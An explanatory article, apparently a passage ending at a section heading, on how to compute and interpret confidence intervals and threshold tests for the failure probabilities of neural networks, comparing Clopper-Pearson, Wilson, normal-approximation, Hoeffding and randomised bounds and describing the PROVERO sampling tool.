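# Confidence intervals for the failure probabilities of neural networks

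## Failure probabilities and what an interval around one claims

A neural network is a mathematical function with many numerical parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Neural networks classify images, steer vehicles and write text. Nobody can tell by reading the parameters what a network will return for a new input, and a network that does well on a large test set can still fail when an input changes slightly. In neural network verification, a branch of computer science, researchers try to prove properties of this behaviour. The standard yes-or-no question is whether any permitted input leads to a forbidden output.

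To ask that question, an engineer first needs a specification, a requirement on the network's output precise enough that every run either meets it or fails it. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) builds its specification from a condition on the inputs, which defines the region of interest, and a condition on the outputs. A verifier returns SAT if it finds an input in the region that breaks the requirement, and UNSAT if it proves that no such input exists. A SAT result doesn't show how often the network fails, because the verifier returns SAT both for a network that fails almost everywhere in the region and for one that fails only in a small part of it. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) contrasts these "hard, yes-or-no problems" with the weaker claim that a network is robust with high probability.

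Quantitative verification is concerned with how often a network violates its specification, rather than whether it ever does. In *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications*, Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019) observe that designers already tend to say that a system behaves properly with high probability, not that it always does. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. Nobody is likely to train one that never errs, and a perfect one would probably be too large to verify. The manufacturer still has to decide whether to deploy an imperfect network, and a failure rate is more useful for that decision than knowing only that a failure exists.

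The worst case still matters, because an attacker can search for failing inputs even when they are rare. But ranking networks by the distance to their nearest failure can give the opposite order from ranking them by failure probability. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, show this with two classifiers around the same input. The first classifier's nearest misclassified point is farther away than the second's, but the first misclassifies most of the surrounding region. The second is therefore the better network to use in a defence that takes a vote over randomly perturbed copies of the input.

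### The failure probability p

"How often" has no meaning until someone says where the inputs come from. The input distribution is the stated probability distribution from which they are taken to come. Write D for it, and let F(x) equal 1 if the network violates the specification on input x and 0 if it does not. The failure probability is then

p = P(F(x) = 1) = E(F(x)), with x drawn from D.

The two expressions are equal because the average of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the fraction of the time it equals 1. Webb and colleagues express this number as an integral of the failure indicator over the input space, weighted by the input density.

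For example, suppose a toy network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and computes one output, y = x1 + x2 − 0.2. The specification requires y to be at least 0, so the network fails where x1 + x2 is below 0.2. The inputs are drawn uniformly from the unit square. The failure region is a right triangle in one corner of the square, with two sides of length 0.2 and an area of 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.02. The square has area 1, so the failure probability p is exactly 0.02.

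The failure probability p depends on the network, the specification and the input distribution, and changing any one of them can change p. If retraining moves the constant in the network from 0.2 to 0.1, the triangle shrinks and p drops to 0.005. If the original network must instead meet a specification that demands an output of at least 0.1, p rises to 0.045. If only the distribution changes, so that inputs come uniformly from the smaller square between 0 and 0.5, the original triangle still has area 0.02 but the square has area 0.25, so p is 0.08. A failure probability quoted without the specification and the distribution is therefore not really a fact about the network, and it is hard to know how to use it.

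The uniform distribution is a choice, like any other distribution. Marzari and colleagues work through a different two-input network on the same unit square, using a grid with steps of 0.01. Of the 10,201 grid points, 8,951 violate the property, and the paper reports the ratio, 87.7%, as the violation rate. This is a probability of failure for inputs sampled uniformly from the square. A rate of this kind measures how much of the input region violates the property. Real aircraft encounters or road scenes are not spread evenly over such a region, so the rate may be far from how often a deployed system violates the property in use.

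Webb and colleagues equate p = 0 with the classical idea of a verified network, which is nearly right. A network that failed only on the diagonal, where x1 = x2, would have p = 0 under the uniform distribution because a line has no area, but a yes-or-no verifier would still find a counterexample.

A language model can give different responses to the same prompt, so its failure probability can be defined over prompts, responses or both. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) samples the input, drawing each token (a word or piece of a word) independently, and estimates how likely the model is to rank one particular token highest as the next one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) fixes the query and estimates how often the sampled output is harmful. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, also fix the prompt, and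 have a judge (a program, model or person) decide whether each response counts as a failure. They then sample the prompts too. A careless summary could give the same p for a model that fails on 1% of responses to one prompt and a model that fails on 1% of prompts, although the two have different defects.

### What the 95% refers to

For the toy network, p comes from the area of a triangle. Networks of practical size have no such shortcut, so the obvious method is to draw inputs at random from D, run the network on them and count the failures. Suppose 1,000 draws produce 26 failures. The point estimate, a single number offered as the value of p, is 26 / 1,000 = 0.026. Another 1,000 draws might give 0.017 or 0.021, and a point estimate alone does not show how far it may be from p.

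A confidence interval is a range computed from random samples by a procedure that captures the true p in at least a stated share of repetitions. This share is the confidence level, usually 95%. For 26 failures in 1,000 samples, a standard method based on the exact binomial distribution gives a 95% interval from about 0.017 to 0.038. Safety requirements often concern only the upper end, so an analyst can instead compute an upper confidence bound, a single limit that is at or above p in at least the stated share of repetitions. For the same data at 95%, it is about 0.036. This is lower than the top of the two-sided interval because the full 5% chance of error is allowed on one side instead of being split between two.

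Coverage is the share of repetitions in which a procedure's interval contains p, which can differ from the stated confidence level. For the toy network with 1,000 draws, the method above gives an interval that excludes the true value of 0.02 when there are 11 or fewer failures, or 30 or more. This happens in about 4% of repetitions, so coverage is about 96%, slightly above the stated level. If a method's assumptions fail, for instance because the draws are not independent, coverage can be well below the stated level, and readers cannot tell this from the interval alone.

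Once computed, a 95% confidence interval does not have a 95% chance of containing p. In the toy network, about one time in a hundred, 1,000 draws will produce 10 failures or fewer. With exactly 10, the method returns an interval from about 0.005 to 0.018. This is a valid 95% confidence interval, but the chance that it contains p is zero, because p is 0.02.

The same logic applies to a real network, but nobody knows p, so nobody can tell whether their interval contains it. The definition treats p as fixed and the interval as random, which *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* gives as the reason people have trouble saying what a computed interval means. In *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) illustrate the point with a deliberately silly procedure for estimating an average from two measurements. It returns the whole number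 line if the first measurement is larger than the second, and an empty interval otherwise. The procedure captures the true average half the time, so it is a valid 50% confidence procedure, yet anyone who sees the result knows for certain whether it succeeded.

Jerzy Neyman, the statistician who introduced confidence intervals in the 1930s, denied that a particular computed interval contains the true value with the stated probability ("The answer is obviously in the negative," quoted by Morey and colleagues). He instead offered a rule of conduct, under which someone who always acts as though the value lies in the 95% interval will, in the long run, be wrong in no more than 5% of cases.

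Few readers interpret a confidence interval according to its definition. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how researchers, students and professionals interpret statistical results. One of the studies gave 562 Dutch students and researchers six false statements about a 95% interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. Experience made no meaningful difference. The review also notes that one research team counted as correct a version of the claim that the true value has a 95% chance of lying in the interval. Lytsy and colleagues reject this reading as incompatible with the definition. They seem to be right about the definition, but it does not answer the question most people are asking.

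The difference matters in practice when the analyst knows something besides the sample. Suppose ten earlier versions of a network all failed on about 2% of inputs, and a barely changed version yields a confidence interval from 0.005 to 0.018. Most engineers would suspect a lucky sample, but a confidence interval doesn't take the earlier results into account, whereas a credible interval can. To compute one, the analyst updates a prior belief about p on the data, then finds a range that contains p with a stated probability under the updated belief.

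Hard bounds, by contrast, are lower and upper limits on p that are proved from the network itself, so they have no sampling error and need no confidence level. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) computed such bounds in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* for ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. For one of these networks, with Gaussian inputs, the probability of meeting the specification lies between 0.923 and 0.972, so p lies between 0.028 and 0.077.

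### Numbers that look like this interval

Many classifiers give each possible answer a score, and the scores often add up to 1. A network might label an image "pedestrian" with a score of 0.98, which people call the network's confidence. This score applies to one input, and a wrong answer can also get a score of 0.98. The failure probability p concerns a whole distribution of inputs, and the confidence level of an interval around p concerns the sampling procedure. The toy network has a p of 0.02 even though it produces no such score.

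A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the next output. For the toy network, the central 95% of outputs run from about 0.02 to 1.58. Every value in that range meets the specification, although the network fails on one input in fifty. Drawing more samples does not narrow the range, because the outputs themselves are that spread out, whereas a confidence interval for p narrows as the sample grows.

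Failure probability also varies between training runs. Training involves chance, for example in the starting values of the parameters, so running the same recipe five times gives five different networks. If three of them failed below 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22 on the toy task, their failure probabilities would be about 0.016, 0.020 and 0.024. A developer can learn about the recipe from that variation. A confidence interval for p describes only one finished network, the one that somebody intends to deploy. The interval can be very narrow, and the next training run can still produce a network whose failure probability is well outside it.

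### Sound and probably sound methods

A verification method is sound if it is never wrong under its assumptions. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) defines this for quantitative claims that at least a given proportion of the input region leads to an acceptable output. Whenever a sound method returns "true", the claim holds. A sound method may still fail to reach an answer. If it always reaches a correct answer, it is also complete.

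In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) distinguish sound methods from probably sound ones, which are wrong with at most a stated probability. Methods that compute hard bounds are sound. Sampling methods are probably sound, because they give a statistical result "with a specified confidence" (*BaB-prob*, 2025). Baluta, Chua and colleagues use the word differently. They call their sampling tool sound, meaning that its verdicts are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, up to a small margin around the threshold, where the user picks δ. By Boetius and colleagues' definition, that tool is probably sound.

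A single result can combine both kinds of guarantee, certain and statistical. Wadhwa and colleagues compute hard bounds on the probability that a language model's response to a given prompt passes the judge, and they label a prompt risky when that probability is provably below a set level. Given the judge, that label is certain. They then apply the computation to a random sample of adversarial prompts to estimate how common risky prompts are in the whole distribution. For every model and task they tested, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of such prompts are risky.

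For high-risk uses such as medicine and autonomous driving, Boetius and colleagues prefer bounds that are certain to contain the failure probability p. Such bounds are better if all else is equal, but they can be wider than a confidence interval. The ACAS Xu range above is 0.049 wide, for a network with only five inputs and a few hundred neurons. For a p in that range, 1,000 random tests would give a 95% confidence interval roughly 0.03 wide. The tests need no knowledge of the network's internals, but intervals computed this way miss p up to one time in twenty.

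## Intervals from independent test samples

Suppose an engineer draws 10,000 inputs independently from the input distribution D, runs the network on each, and counts 3 failures. The point estimate is 3 / 10,000 = 0.0003, or 0.03%. Every draw fails with the same probability p, and no draw affects another, so the number of failures X in n draws follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = k) = C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k),

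where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n draws fail. As Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, observes, the binomial is unusual among statistical models because analysts can often be sure that it describes their data exactly. Test inputs that a computer draws from a stated distribution are about as good a case as anyone could ask for. Test sets collected in other ways may contain dependent samples, a problem for a later section.

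### The Clopper-Pearson interval

In 1934 Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published an interval that uses the binomial distribution directly. Their method rejects values of p that would make the observed count too surprising. A 95% interval allows a total error α of 5%, split into 2.5% for each direction. If p were 0.005%, the 10,000 draws would contain half a failure on average, and 3 or more failures would occur only 1.4% of the time. If p were 0.1%, they would contain 10 failures on average, and 3 or fewer would occur only 1.0% of the time. Both probabilities are below 2.5%, so the method rejects both values of p. It keeps p = 0.05%, because 3 or fewer failures would then occur about 27% of the time.

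The interval contains every candidate that the method keeps. With x observed failures, its lower end p_L and upper end p_U solve

P(X ≥ x) = α/2 when p = p_L, and P(X ≤ x) = α/2 when p = p_U.

For x = 3 and n = 10,000, the 95% interval runs from about 0.006% to 0.088%. The same method produced the interval in the previous section for 26 failures in 1,000 draws.

Nobody has to search for the two ends by trial and error. Imagine n random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and count a number as a failure if it is below p. At least x of them are failures exactly when the x-th smallest is at or below p. The x-th smallest of n uniform numbers follows a known distribution, the Beta distribution with parameters x and n − x + 1, so P(X ≥ x) is the probability that such a Beta variable is at most p. Solving for p therefore means looking up a quantile, the value below which a given share of a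 distribution lies. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), a study of confidence intervals for medical imaging systems, gives the result in the form that software uses:

p_L = the α/2 quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

p_U = the 1 − α/2 quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

In the example, the lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(3, 9,998) and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(4, 9,997). Any statistics package can compute both.

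The method's coverage is at least 95% for every p and every n. The interval lies wholly below the true p only when the probability of a count at or below the observed one is under 2.5%. The counts that meet this condition are all those up to some cutoff, so their total probability is also under 2.5%. By the same argument, the interval lies wholly above p with probability under 2.5%, so it misses p with probability under 5%.

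### Three other intervals for the same data

The table compares Clopper-Pearson with three common alternatives. The coverage column assumes a true p of 0.03%.

| Method | 95% interval, 3 failures in 10,000 | Coverage if p = 0.03% | Guaranteed for every p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.006% to 0.088% | 98.8% | Yes |
| Normal approximation | −0.004% to 0.064% | 79.7% | No |
| Wilson | 0.010% to 0.088% | 96.6% | No |
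| Hoeffding | 0.03% ± 1.36 percentage points | almost 100% | Yes |

The normal approximation, also called the Wald interval, is the one in most introductory textbooks. Write p̂ for the point estimate and z for 1.96, the multiplier that goes with 95% under the normal curve. The interval is

p̂ ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

An analyst can replace the negative lower end with zero and lose nothing. The upper end is a more serious problem because it is too low. If p were 0.064%, 3 or fewer failures would still occur about 12% of the time, so the interval excludes higher values of p that fit the data quite well, which can make the network seem safer than it is. The formula is symmetric about the estimate, whereas the binomial distribution for a rare event has a long right tail. The formula also uses p̂ to estimate the spread of the data, so a sample with unusually few failures gives an interval that is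 both too low and too narrow. For example, if p is 0.03%, a sample with one failure gives an upper end of 0.0296%, which is slightly below p.

Increasing the sample size does not reliably improve coverage. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, computed the coverage of this interval for a true p of 0.5%. Coverage rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 draws, then drops to 79.2% at 592 because the interval for a single failure no longer reaches p. Textbooks commonly advise using the formula only when some expected count is at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show that even when np(1 − p) is at least 5, coverage can still fall to 87.5% or lower in large samples. They conclude that nobody should use the interval, and none of the statisticians who commented on their paper defended it for practical work.

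Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, also relies on the normal curve, but it takes the spread from each candidate p instead of from the estimate. It keeps every p for which

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n).

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are

(x + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± (z/(n + z²)) √(n p̂(1 − p̂) + z²/4).

In the example, the centre is 4.92 / 10,003.84, or 0.049%, and the half-width is 0.039 percentage points. The centre is higher than the estimate by roughly as much as if the engineer had seen two more failures and two more successes. Agresti and Coull (1998), in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions*, used this to give students a simple method, which is to add two failures and two successes and then use the textbook formula.

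Wilson's upper end nearly matches Clopper-Pearson's, but its lower end is higher, at 0.010% compared with 0.006%. If p were 0.010%, 3 or more failures would occur about 8% of the time instead of the intended 2.5%. Wilson's method rejects low values of p too readily because the normal curve underestimates the probability of unusually high counts of a rare event.

Hoeffding's interval comes from an inequality that holds for the average of any independent quantities between 0 and 1:

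P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

Setting the right-hand side to α and solving gives ε = √(ln(2/α)/(2n)), which is 0.0136 for 10,000 draws at 95%. The half-width is 1.36 percentage points whether the engineer sees 3 failures or 5,000, because the inequality allows for the worst case, p = 1/2. At p = 0.03%, the standard deviation of the point estimate is about 29 times smaller than in that case. Hoeffding's interval and Clopper-Pearson's both guarantee at least 95% coverage, but with 3 failures Hoeffding's upper end is 1.39%, about 16 times higher than Clopper-Pearson's. There is little reason to use Hoeffding's inequality for a count of failures, though it is still useful for averages of graded scores, where the binomial distribution does not apply.

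### When the test finds no failures

A good network may well pass all 10,000 tests. The normal approximation then collapses to a single point, from 0 to 0, which would amount to a claim of perfection. The binomial distribution gives a sensible answer with almost no work. The probability of seeing no failures in n draws is (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this probability has shrunk to α:

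(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n).

For 10,000 draws with no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability at 95% confidence is 0.02995%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = α gives n ln(1 − p) = ln α. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, and ln 0.05 is −2.996, so the bound is approximately 3/n. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 99.9% it becomes 6.9.

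Showing that a failure probability is very low takes many tests, even if none of them fail. To conclude with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, the engineer needs 2,995,731 draws without a failure. For 99% confidence, the number is about 4.6 million. If the plan allows for one failure, the 95% figure rises from 3.0 to 4.7 million. The engineer has to choose the plan before testing starts, because someone who sees a failure and just keeps testing is following a stopping rule, which the next section covers.

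For zero failures in n samples, the two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval ends at 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), while the one-sided upper bound is 1 − α^(1/n). Agresti and Coull approximate the two-sided 95% limit as 3.69/n. With no failures in 10,000 samples, the two-sided interval therefore runs from 0 to 0.037%, while the one-sided bound is 0.030%. The two-sided method allows a 2.5% chance that the lower end is too high. When there are no failures, the lower end is 0 and can't be too high, so this allowance seems unnecessary. People may therefore be tempted to report a two-sided interval when there are failures and switch to the one-sided bound of 3/n when there are none.

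That switch breaks the guarantee. Suppose p is 0.03%. No failures occur in 5.0% of repetitions, and the one-sided bound is then 0.02995%, just below p. Eight or more failures occur in another 1.2%, and the two-sided interval then lies entirely above p. The combined procedure therefore misses p in 6.2% of repetitions, more than the nominal 5%. An analyst who cares only about the upper end should choose a one-sided bound beforehand and use it whatever the count. For 3 failures in 10,000, that bound is 0.078%, compared with 0.088% for the upper end of the two-sided interval.

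The one-sided case also needs its own formula. Wilson's method with the one-sided multiplier of 1.645 gives an upper bound of 0.027% for 10,000 draws without a failure. If p is just above that value, a test of 10,000 draws has no failures 6.7% of the time, so the bound falls below p more often than the stated 5%. Thulin leaves the one-sided versions of both the Wilson and the normal intervals out of his comparison because they perform poorly.

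### How the width depends on the number of draws

If the failure rate in the sample stays at 0.03% while the sample grows, the Clopper-Pearson interval narrows as follows.

| Draws | Failures | 95% interval | Width in percentage points | Width divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 0.006% to 0.088% | 0.081 | 2.7 |
| 100,000 | 30 | 0.020% to 0.043% | 0.023 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 300 | 0.0267% to 0.0336% | 0.0069 | 0.23 |

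Ten times as many draws narrow the interval by a factor of 3.6 at the first step and 3.3 at the second, approaching the square root of 10, about 3.2. When there are many failures, the half-width is close to z √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving it takes four times as many draws. When there are no failures, the upper bound is about 3/n, so ten times as many draws, still without a failure, make it ten times lower. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, describes these as two regimes, one in which the expected number of failures is large and one in which it is around 1. A developer usually starts in the regime with few expected failures and moves into the other as failures accumulate.

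For a rare event, an absolute half-width is hard to judge without the estimate beside it, so engineers often set a relative target. Let r be the half-width divided by p. Solving r p = z √(p(1 − p)/n) for n gives

n = z²(1 − p)/(r² p).

For a relative half-width of 10% at p = 0.0001, this is 3.84 × 0.9999 / (0.01 × 0.0001), or about 3.8 million draws, which would contain about 384 failures. The expected number of failures, np, is close to z²/r² for any small p, so 10% relative precision takes about 384 failures and 50% takes about 15. Finding 384 failures takes more draws as p shrinks, about 384 million at a p of one in a million. A separate section covers methods that find rare failures faster than plain sampling.

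The formula contains p, which the engineer doesn't know before testing and usually replaces with a guess. That guess can be badly wrong. If p is 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, the same 3.8 million draws will contain only about 38 failures, and the relative half-width will be about 32%. As Thulin warns, the phrase "plus or minus" can also mislead, because good intervals for small probabilities are lopsided. With 3 failures in 10,000 draws, the Clopper-Pearson interval extends 0.024 percentage points below the estimate and 0.058 above it.

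Thulin also derived a sample-size formula for the Clopper-Pearson interval itself. For an interval of expected total width d it is

n = (2z²pq + 2z √(z²p²q² + dpq) + d)/d², with q = 1 − p,

rounded up to a whole number. With p = 0.0001 and d = 0.00002, the same 10% target, it gives about 3.94 million draws. The coverage guarantee therefore adds less than 3% to the testing budget.

Hoeffding's inequality also yields a sample size, n = ln(2/α)/(2ε²), which doesn't require a guess at the failure probability. For the 10% target at p = 0.0001, however, n is about 18 billion draws. *Confidence Intervals*, a documentation page for UPPAAL, a tool for verifying models of real-time systems, calculates that a half-width of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 simulation runs under Hoeffding's formula, whatever the probability. UPPAAL uses Clopper-Pearson instead and stops once the interval is narrow enough.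 This takes at most 411 runs, when the probability is near one half, and may take only 72 when the probability is near zero.

None of these formulas depends on the network's number of inputs, number of layers or any other part of its structure. Each draw contributes only a pass or a fail, so a network with a million inputs needs no more draws than one with five, though each run takes longer. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024) used *SAVER*, a toolbox that verifies neural networks by sampling, to test a network with 4 inputs and two layers of 10 neurons. They needed 3,800,452 samples for an error of at most 0.001 at 99.9% confidence, and an image classifier would need the same number.

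Their formula is the same as Hoeffding's, although it comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. At p = 0.0001, a Clopper-Pearson interval from that many draws would be about 60 times narrower at the same confidence level, so most of the margin is unnecessary for a single fixed requirement. The larger margin is useful when an engineer wants to see how p changes as the requirement gets stricter. The toolbox measures how far each output lies from the edge of the permitted set, and the inequality bounds the error for every possible position of that edge at once, so the engineer can read the whole curve from one sample.

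### Exact against approximate intervals

Statisticians call the Clopper-Pearson interval "exact" because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation to it. Its coverage is usually higher than 95%, because the error cannot be exactly 2.5% on each side for every p. With n draws, there are only n + 1 possible failure counts, and so only n + 1 possible intervals.

In the example, the interval misses p less often than the method allows. If p is 0.03%, the interval lies wholly above p only when the count is 8 or more, which happens 1.2% of the time. Excluding p at a count of 7 as well would raise this to 3.4%, over the 2.5% limit. The interval can never lie wholly below p, because even a count of zero gives an upper end of 0.037%. Coverage is therefore 98.8%. With 10,000 draws, the two-sided method covers any p under 0.037% at least 97.5% of the time, because the interval can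 miss such a p only by lying above it.

Agresti and Coull object to requiring at least 95% coverage in the worst case. They think most people who read "95%" expect a method to be right about 95% of the time over the many problems they use it on. They averaged coverage over all values of p from 0 to 1, weighted equally. With 100 draws, the average was 96.5% for Clopper-Pearson, 95.1% for Wilson and 92.2% for the normal approximation. With only 5 draws, Clopper-Pearson averaged 99.0% and Wilson 95.5%. Brown and colleagues agree and call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative". They add that most statistical models are approximate, so a strict guarantee often rests on assumptions that hold only roughly.

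In the discussion printed with Brown and colleagues' paper, the statistician George Casella replied, "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" In the same discussion, Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that covering too often is a lesser fault than covering too seldom, and asked how much is really lost by it. They compared approximate intervals with two that guarantee coverage and are shorter than Clopper-Pearson intervals. In samples of 25, these two were at most 0.025 longer than the shortest approximate interval. Brown and colleagues answered that this difference can be 8% to 10% of the length, which they did not consider negligible.

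Shorter guaranteed intervals have drawbacks. The shortest, due to Blyth, Still and Casella, can produce a 90% interval that is not contained in the 95% interval from the same data, and some of the others can split into two pieces. Thulin prefers Clopper-Pearson for that reason. He finds that in large samples it is longer than Wilson's interval by about 1/n on average, almost regardless of p and the confidence level. Widening an approximate interval until its coverage never falls below the nominal level is not an easy way to get a shorter interval with the same guarantee. In one of his comparisons, with p = 0.5 and a target width of 0.04, an interval widened in this way needed 186 more observations than Clopper-Pearson.

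For neural networks, the dispute depends on where p is likely to lie. Averaging coverage over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives almost no weight to failure probabilities below 0.1%, which are the ones a safety analyst cares about. Agresti and Coull also tried an average concentrated around 10%, but that is still far too high. They acknowledge that the Wilson interval's coverage drops sharply to about 84% in a narrow region near zero, and that a larger sample moves this region closer to zero but does not make the drop smaller. With 10,000 draws, a network that fails once in 60,000 inputs is in that region. At least one failure occurs in 15% of such tests, and the Wilson interval then lies wholly above p.

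This error overstates the danger, so an analyst might accept it. For small counts, the upper end of Wilson's two-sided interval is slightly higher than Clopper-Pearson's. But Wilson's interval then has little advantage. With 3 failures in 10,000, it is less than 5% narrower than Clopper-Pearson's, and only because its lower end is higher. Agresti and Coull's simplified recipe gives 0.006% to 0.094%, which is wider than the exact interval. The case for approximate intervals is good for opinion polls and classroom examples, but it seems weak for rare failures, where the exact interval's guarantee adds so little width.

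### The randomised version

Voráček notes that Clopper-Pearson bounds are the tightest one-sided bounds that depend only on the data, but they still contain the true probability more often than their stated confidence level requires. With 10,000 draws, no sample can produce a 95% upper bound below 0.02995%, so for any smaller p the coverage is 100%. He studies the certification of image classifiers from their answers to randomly perturbed inputs, where the excess coverage lowers the certified radius, explained in a later section.

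His remedy, which builds on a 1950 proposal by W. L. Stevens, is to add a random number to the calculation. After counting x failures, the analyst draws W uniformly between 0 and 1. The upper bound is then the largest p for which

P(X < x) + W · P(X = x) > α.

When W is 1, this is the ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound for x failures, and when W is 0, it is the bound for x − 1. Other values of W give bounds in between. For 3 failures in 10,000, the 95% bound ranges from 0.063% to 0.078%, and W = 0.5 gives 0.072%. Because the random number lets the bound take values between those for whole counts, the probability of error can equal the allowed level exactly.

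Voráček proves that the one-sided version has coverage of exactly 1 − α for every p. Voráček also proves that it is optimal, in that no other method with at least that coverage includes any given false value beyond p, in the direction of the bound, less often. The optimality proof treats the interval as a test between the true value and the false one, then applies the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful test between two hypotheses. The gain over the ordinary bound is largest when failures are rare. For 10,000 draws with no failures, the randomised bound averages about 0.020%, compared with 0.030% for the ordinary one.

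Because W is random, two engineers with identical data will report different bounds, and one who dislikes the result can quietly draw W again. Fixing W before the test and publishing it would prevent the redrawing, but engineers with the same data would still report different bounds. When the test produces no failures, there is also a one in twenty chance that W is 0.05 or less, in which case no value of p satisfies the condition and the interval is empty. Exact coverage makes this unavoidable, because a network with p = 0 never fails, and a method that covers 0 exactly 95% of the time has to exclude it in the other 5%. A reviewer who receives an empty interval knows that it is wrong. In a safety analysis the ordinary bound is easier to defend, even though it is wider than it needs to be.

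## Testing against a threshold and stopping early

An engineer often mainly needs to decide whether the failure probability p is below a threshold θ, the largest value a safety requirement allows. This can take far fewer draws than estimating p. If θ is 1%, for example, the engineer doesn't need to know whether p is 0.01% or 0.02%, and if 5 of the first 10 draws fail, there is little point in running the rest of a planned 10,000. But saving those draws requires stopping early, and the intervals in the previous section are valid only if the number of draws is fixed in advance.

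Any confidence interval computed from a fixed number of draws gives a decision. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2024), Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues answer "yes" if the upper end is at or below the threshold θ, "no" if the lower end is at or above θ, and "unknown" otherwise. More draws make "unknown" rarer, but no number of draws rules it out, because the failure probability p can be arbitrarily close to θ.

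### What a "yes" leaves open

PROVERO, the sampling tool that Baluta and colleagues built for neural networks, avoids most "unknown" answers by allowing a margin above the threshold. The user picks θ, a tolerance η and a chance of error δ, and the tool should then satisfy

P(answer is "yes") ≥ 1 − δ if p ≤ θ,

P(answer is "no") ≥ 1 − δ if p > θ + η.

If p lies between θ and θ + η, either answer is acceptable, so a "yes" is evidence only that p is at most θ + η. In one set of experiments, θ was 0.0001 and η was 0.001, so a "yes" was consistent with any p up to 0.0011, eleven times the threshold. An engineer who has to show that p is at most 0.001 should choose θ and η so that they add up to 0.001, but some networks that meet the requirement will then get a "no".

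### How PROVERO decides

The tool is built from one small test, which takes two thresholds, θ1 and θ2, with θ1 the lower. It draws N inputs and compares the share that fail with a cut-off t between the thresholds. A share at or below t gives "yes", and a higher share gives "no". If the test may err with probability δ′, the formulas are

N = (√(3θ1) + √(2θ2))² ln(1/δ′) / (θ2 − θ1)²,

t = θ1 + (θ2 − θ1) √(3θ1) / (√(3θ1) + √(2θ2)).

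Both come from Chernoff bounds, which limit how often a sample average strays far from its true value. Because the squared gap between the thresholds is in the denominator, a test with a wide gap is cheap. PROVERO therefore starts with wide gaps and narrows them only if it has to:

1. It tests the pair 0 and θ. A "yes" here ends the run with "yes".
2. It tests the pair θ + η and 1. A "no" here ends the run with "no".
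3. If neither test ends the run, it halves both gaps by moving the outer threshold inwards, and repeats. It skips any pair whose gap is no wider than η.
4. When both gaps have shrunk to η, it tests the pair θ and θ + η and reports the result.

Each test draws new samples and could be wrong, so the tool divides δ among them. The number of tests is at most

n = 3 + log₂(θ/η) + log₂((1 − θ − η)/η),

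where a negative logarithm counts as zero, and each test gets an error chance of δ/n. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule called the union bound, so the whole run errs with probability at most δ.

Baluta and colleagues illustrate the saving with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. Their formula for plain estimation, 12 ln(1/δ)/η², requires over 55 million draws whatever p is. If p is 0.3, they report that PROVERO needs 4,246. The formulas give these first four tests:

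| Thresholds | Draws | Result that ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 152 | "Yes" if there are no failures |
| 0.101 and 1 | 37 | "No" if there are 14 or more |
| 0.05 and 0.1 | 2,110 | "Yes" if there are 154 or fewer |
| 0.101 and 0.5505 | 96 | "No" if there are 25 or more |

With p = 0.3, about one run in five ends at the second test, after 189 draws. Most of the others end at the fourth test, after 2,395 draws, and nearly all the rest end in the next round, after about 13,000. The figure of 4,246 is presumably some kind of average.

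The 55 million figure is a weak baseline. A single fixed-size test using exact binomial probabilities could separate 0.1 from 0.101 with the same error chances in about 2 million draws. PROVERO still needs far fewer here, because 0.3 is far from the threshold.

### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

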